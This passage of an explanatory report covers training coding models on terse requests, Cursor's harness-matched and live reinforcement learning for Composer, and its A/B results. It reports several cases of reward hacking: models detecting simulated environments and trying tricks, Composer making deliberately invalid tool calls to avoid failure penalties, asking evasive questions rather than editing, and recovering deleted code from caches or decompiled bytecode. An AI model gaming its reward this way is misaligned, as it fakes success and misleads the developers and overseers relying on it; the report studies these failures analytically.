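| Agent's information | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Short issue only | 22.4% | – |
| With questions from the 8B model after SFT | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| With questions from the 8B model after SFT and RL | 36.8% | 3.0 |
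| With questions from GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Full issue | 41.6% | – |

The trained questioner recovered 75% of the success lost when issues were shortened. It solved three more issues than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but asked two fewer questions per issue. SFT on shortened issues achieved almost nothing by itself. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell back to 24.4%, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the new prompts.

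This method reduces prompt shift by changing the prompt. The user's answers turn a terse request into something more like the full prompts that coding models learn from, so the coding model needs no retraining. The method relies on a user who knows the answers and is patient enough to give them, and a simulated user with access to the full issue is ideal in both respects. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that error details were the most valuable information, though with wide uncertainty, whereas in RealSWE the desired behaviour was the most valuable. The two findings are compatible because RealSWE always kept the description of the problem.

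Training on vague requests might make a model slightly worse on clear ones. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes training an agent with simulated users who give either vague or precise prompts. The agent's success rate on the original, precise SWE-bench prompts fell from 55.8% to about 53.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Even if the loss is real, it may be worth accepting. Only 12% of requests in the invented deployment mix are full, so losing 2.8 points on them would lower overall success by about 0.3 points, and a gain of 0.4 points on terse requests would make up for it.

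None of these experiments trains a coding model on real or shortened requests and then measures its patches on developers' own requests. Such a test should use the same source of responses for the full and short versions, to isolate the effect of the prompts. If only the short requests had pseudo-labelled responses, the model might improve just from imitating a stronger one. The training prompts should also contain the system message, tool descriptions and files that the product supplies, since adding similar material to chat data helped a little in Anthropic's experiments on conduct.

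## Training inside the product and on live developer traffic

A company that owns the product around its coding model can train the model inside the product's harness and use developers' reactions to the released model as rewards. Cursor has described doing both with its Composer models. Nearly all public information about this work comes from Cursor, which sells the product and chose which results to publish.

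### Tasks and tools copied from the product

For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor's researchers chose RL tasks to reflect the most common uses of the product. Besides changing code, *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists answering questions, writing plans, sorting out version-control problems and monitoring long jobs, all of which are similar to requests developers often made in SWE-chat. The researchers show their mix of training tasks but not the mix of real requests, so outsiders can't check how well the two match. Later in training, they sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns an attempt took. This may well have helped the model learn, but it moved the training mix away from the common requests.

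Each training attempt ran in a virtual machine containing a codebase and the same kinds of tools as Cursor's app. Some tools, such as semantic search, depend on the company's servers, so the researchers ran a separate copy of the product's backend for training. They deliberately kept a few differences. For example, stricter checks on tool arguments taught the model to make precise calls, and removing certain tools made the model easier to steer.

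One reason to match the harness is that models are trained with particular tools. According to Heule and Katz in *Continually improving our agent harness*, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Models from either company can use both formats, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and leads to more mistakes, so Cursor gives each model the format it had in training. The same problem arises when a user switches models mid-conversation, because the new model receives a history full of another model's tool calls. Heule and Katz don't say how many extra mistakes result.

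Another reason is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that its environment is artificial. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect this during RL and try tricks to earn a higher reward. These tricks may be useless or harmful to a real user.

The scores for Kimi K2.5, the open model from which Cursor built Composer 2, suggest that familiarity with the harness matters.

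| Model and source of the score | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2, in Cursor's harness | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual when both ran in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi's developer reported. Much of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from learning to work in Cursor's harness, though the developer's test may also have differed in other ways, such as its prompts or time limits. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, most of the gain remains even against the developer's reported score.

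Independent tests of the next version, Composer 2.5, are consistent with this. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a combined index of coding-agent benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in their own developers' harnesses at high reasoning settings, but both scored lower than Composer 2.5 in Cursor's command-line tool. Differences in reasoning settings could explain part of the drop.

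Cassano says that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product, and thinks Composer would know what to do there even without a system prompt. A model this specialised in one harness could do worse in another, or after an update to its own. Heule and Katz describe how Cursor has removed most of the code snippets and folder listings that it used to put in every prompt, leaving the agent to fetch them when needed. Every change like this alters the deployment prompts, even if developers type the same things as before.

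### Rewards for communication and effort

Because a model can pass every test and still be unpleasant to work with, Cursor's researchers added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. They also watched for new behaviors during training and adjusted the rewards when necessary. For example, the model started to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything instead of its other tools.

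A further penalty discourages unnecessary work:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and $k$ and $q$ control the curve. If $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while going from 99 to 102 units adds only 0.3. This strongly encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly but lets it keep working on hard ones. The curve is meant to reflect how developers feel about waiting, although the researchers don't say how they chose it.

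### One cycle of live training

However faithful the harness, a simulated task has no real developer in it. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Their solution, which they call real-time RL, is to train on the reactions of actual users. One cycle works as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model (a checkpoint) to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.
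2. Software in the editor records how they respond, over interactions that add up to billions of tokens.
3. A data pipeline turns these responses into rewards.
4. The training system calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
5. The team tests the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, for signs that it has become worse.
6. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

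The whole process takes about five hours, so the data stays fully or nearly on-policy, and the training prompts are only hours older than the next deployment prompts. In principle, the loop reduces both prompt shift and response shift.

Jackson and colleagues don't give a formula for the rewards, but they may be similar to two measures that Heule and Katz say Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's proposed changes still in the codebase after fixed intervals. The second uses a language model to classify the user's next message, with a move to the next feature treated as a sign of satisfaction and a pasted error trace as a sign of failure. Both measures can mislead, since a developer may delete good code after a change of plan or paste an error from an unrelated bug.

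Live training also gets less information from each request. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied Cursor's inference systems, explains in the interview with Sequoia Capital that in simulation the model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, and the trainer can compare them. A live request normally gets one attempt. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all requests and 10% of the time on the other half. The variance of a single result is then 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between requests and 0.09 from differences between attempts at the same request. Repeated attempts let the trainer remove the 0.16, which contains no information about which behaviour works better. Having only one attempt per request is one reason live training needs large batches.

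Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first and adds live training at the end, when the model is already good enough to release. Early failures then waste some computing time instead of annoying customers. Live training also depends on user feedback, and users won't give feedback on a model they don't want to use.

### Small gains in an A/B test

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions of the model. Edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error, starting rates or test duration, and don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test.

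Random noise is probably not the biggest problem. If 80% of edits persisted beforehand, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to 81.8%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 7,300 independent edits in each group. More are needed in practice because edits from the same developer are not independent, but a product that collects billions of tokens per cycle can probably supply them.

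The changes could reflect an agent that attempts fewer risky edits, not one that makes better edits. Suppose an agent handles 80 easy requests, where 90% of its edits persist, and 20 risky ones, where 50% do. Its overall rate is 82%. If it stops attempting six of the risky edits, the rate rises to 84.0%, a relative gain of 2.5%, even though its edits are no better. Average latency and complaints about bad edits might fall too. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often each version edited code in the A/B test, so this explanation remains possible.

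The same issue appears in Cursor's figures for Tab, its earlier autocomplete model. Cursor reported in September 2025 that a version trained on live reactions made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). This is still an improvement for autocomplete, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people who can keep typing without them. But an agent does not help in the same way by avoiding a task it was given.

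The test also can't separate the value of live data from the value of more training. Cursor could make a better comparison by giving one copy of the model extra training on live sessions and another copy the same amount on simulated tasks. It could then assign users to the two copies at random and have reviewers who don't know which copy did the work judge a sample of the results.

### Broken tool calls and evasive questions

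Composer learned two ways to exploit the live rewards. At first, the training pipeline discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing.

Training discarded broken calls but still encouraged them, probably because valid attempts at hard tasks usually failed and lost probability, while nothing lowered the probability of a broken call. The lost probability went to responses that training had not judged, as in the examples of likelihood displacement under DPO. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

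The other failure was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they had not changed the reward, but they don't publish the change.

This failure is awkward because a question is sometimes the right response to a short prompt, such as a bug report that leaves out the desired behaviour. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question earns nothing. If an edit has a 30% chance of acceptance, its expected reward is −0.4. The model then earns more by asking a question, whether the request is unclear or just difficult.

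One solution is to reward the edit that follows the user's answer and subtract a penalty for interrupting them with a question, such as 0.2 points. If the answer raises the chance of acceptance from 30% to 80%, asking is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points, compared with −0.4 for guessing. If the task is difficult but already clear, the answer leaves the chance at 30% and asking is worth −0.6, so the model should try the edit without asking. This method needs a reward that spans several turns, and it fails if the user leaves without answering.

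Restoring the old editing rate would not be enough, because a model could ask as many questions as before but about the wrong requests. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate evaluations for ambiguous prompts and for questions that the agent should answer without editing code. Together these could catch errors in both directions, but the report gives no scores for either.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users object to hacks that would pass a benchmark, and each hack becomes a bug report. This holds only if the reward or the monitoring detects users' dissatisfaction. The team found the evasive questions through monitoring, even though the model was already working with real users and its rewards came from their behaviour.

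### Requests and outcomes missing from the loop

Live data come from people who keep using the product. Suppose 10 of every 100 users complain in one week, and 4 of them then leave. If everyone else behaves as before, the complaint rate falls from 10% to 6.3% (6 of 96) with no change to the model. Counting departures as failures would help, but people also leave because they finish a project or change jobs. Heavy users can also dominate the rewards, as they can dominate a monitoring sample.

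Live traffic provides little training data on rare requests. In a batch of a million sessions, a type of request that makes up one in 100,000 appears about ten times, normally with one attempt each. Ten noisy signals are a poor basis for training, and if the request involves something like restoring a damaged database, letting the model experiment would be dangerous. Simulation could provide 128 attempts at each of those ten tasks without risk to anyone's data.

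Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could help with work that is common in one company but rare overall. But a single company generates much less data than Cursor's whole user base. A company with 200 developers who each send 20 requests a day would produce about 830 requests in an average five-hour cycle. The training system would have to collect data for much longer before each update, and an A/B test of the size calculated above would take about four days even if every request led to an edit.

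Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole or a slow memory leak may take weeks to appear, which is too late for a short training cycle. With five-hour cycles, the model would have been updated 144 times in the 30 days after it wrote the faulty code. Feedback about the defect could still improve tests or simulated tasks, but it would no longer be on-policy data. Longer tasks also delay feedback, though less severely. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user returns, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, and Cassano says that the training cycle will eventually have to lengthen.

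Private code is another gap in the training data. Cursor may train on agent sessions from users who have not turned on Privacy Mode, and companies with confidential projects are more likely to turn it on.

Storing coding sessions can be risky even when a company has permission to train on them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, describes how an attacker used a key exposed by Fireworks to copy agent sessions that Cursor had permission to use for training. A few contained passwords or access keys that Cursor had not removed, and the attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's other systems. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode. Most of the sessions dated from 2025, and Cursor doesn't say that they came from the live loop, but anyone who trains on real sessions has to handle similar records.

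### Later models and an outside attempt

Cursor emphasises other methods in its announcements of later models. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and the model cheated on them in new ways. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered a function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. A developer who asks for a new feature has no deleted original to recover, so rewarding the model for recovering deleted code would teach it a skill of little use in deployment.

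In July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor said the training data accidentally included an old copy of its own codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. In live training, CursorBench is one of the checks a new checkpoint must pass, so if answers leak into the training data, a model could become worse at unfamiliar work without a drop in its score.

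Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer RL run that favoured tasks lasting many hours, and says the model was also trained to understand the harness of another product, Grok Bot. Harness matching has therefore continued, but it is unclear whether these models went through the live loop, because none of the three announcements mentions updating a model every few hours from users' reactions.

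The closest outside attempt to reproduce Cursor's approach concerns autocomplete. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified editor extension that records whether a user accepts a suggestion within ten seconds. The team had too few users to train on their responses, so it used a language model to score the suggestions instead. Training on about 3,000 Python examples raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly higher than the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

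The same kind of judge supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the small model may partly have learned the judge's preferences. The experiment shows that the training software works, but it doesn't test whether live requests reduce prompt shift. To test that, an outside team would need an editor with many regular users who agree to share their sessions, which is much harder to obtain than the software.
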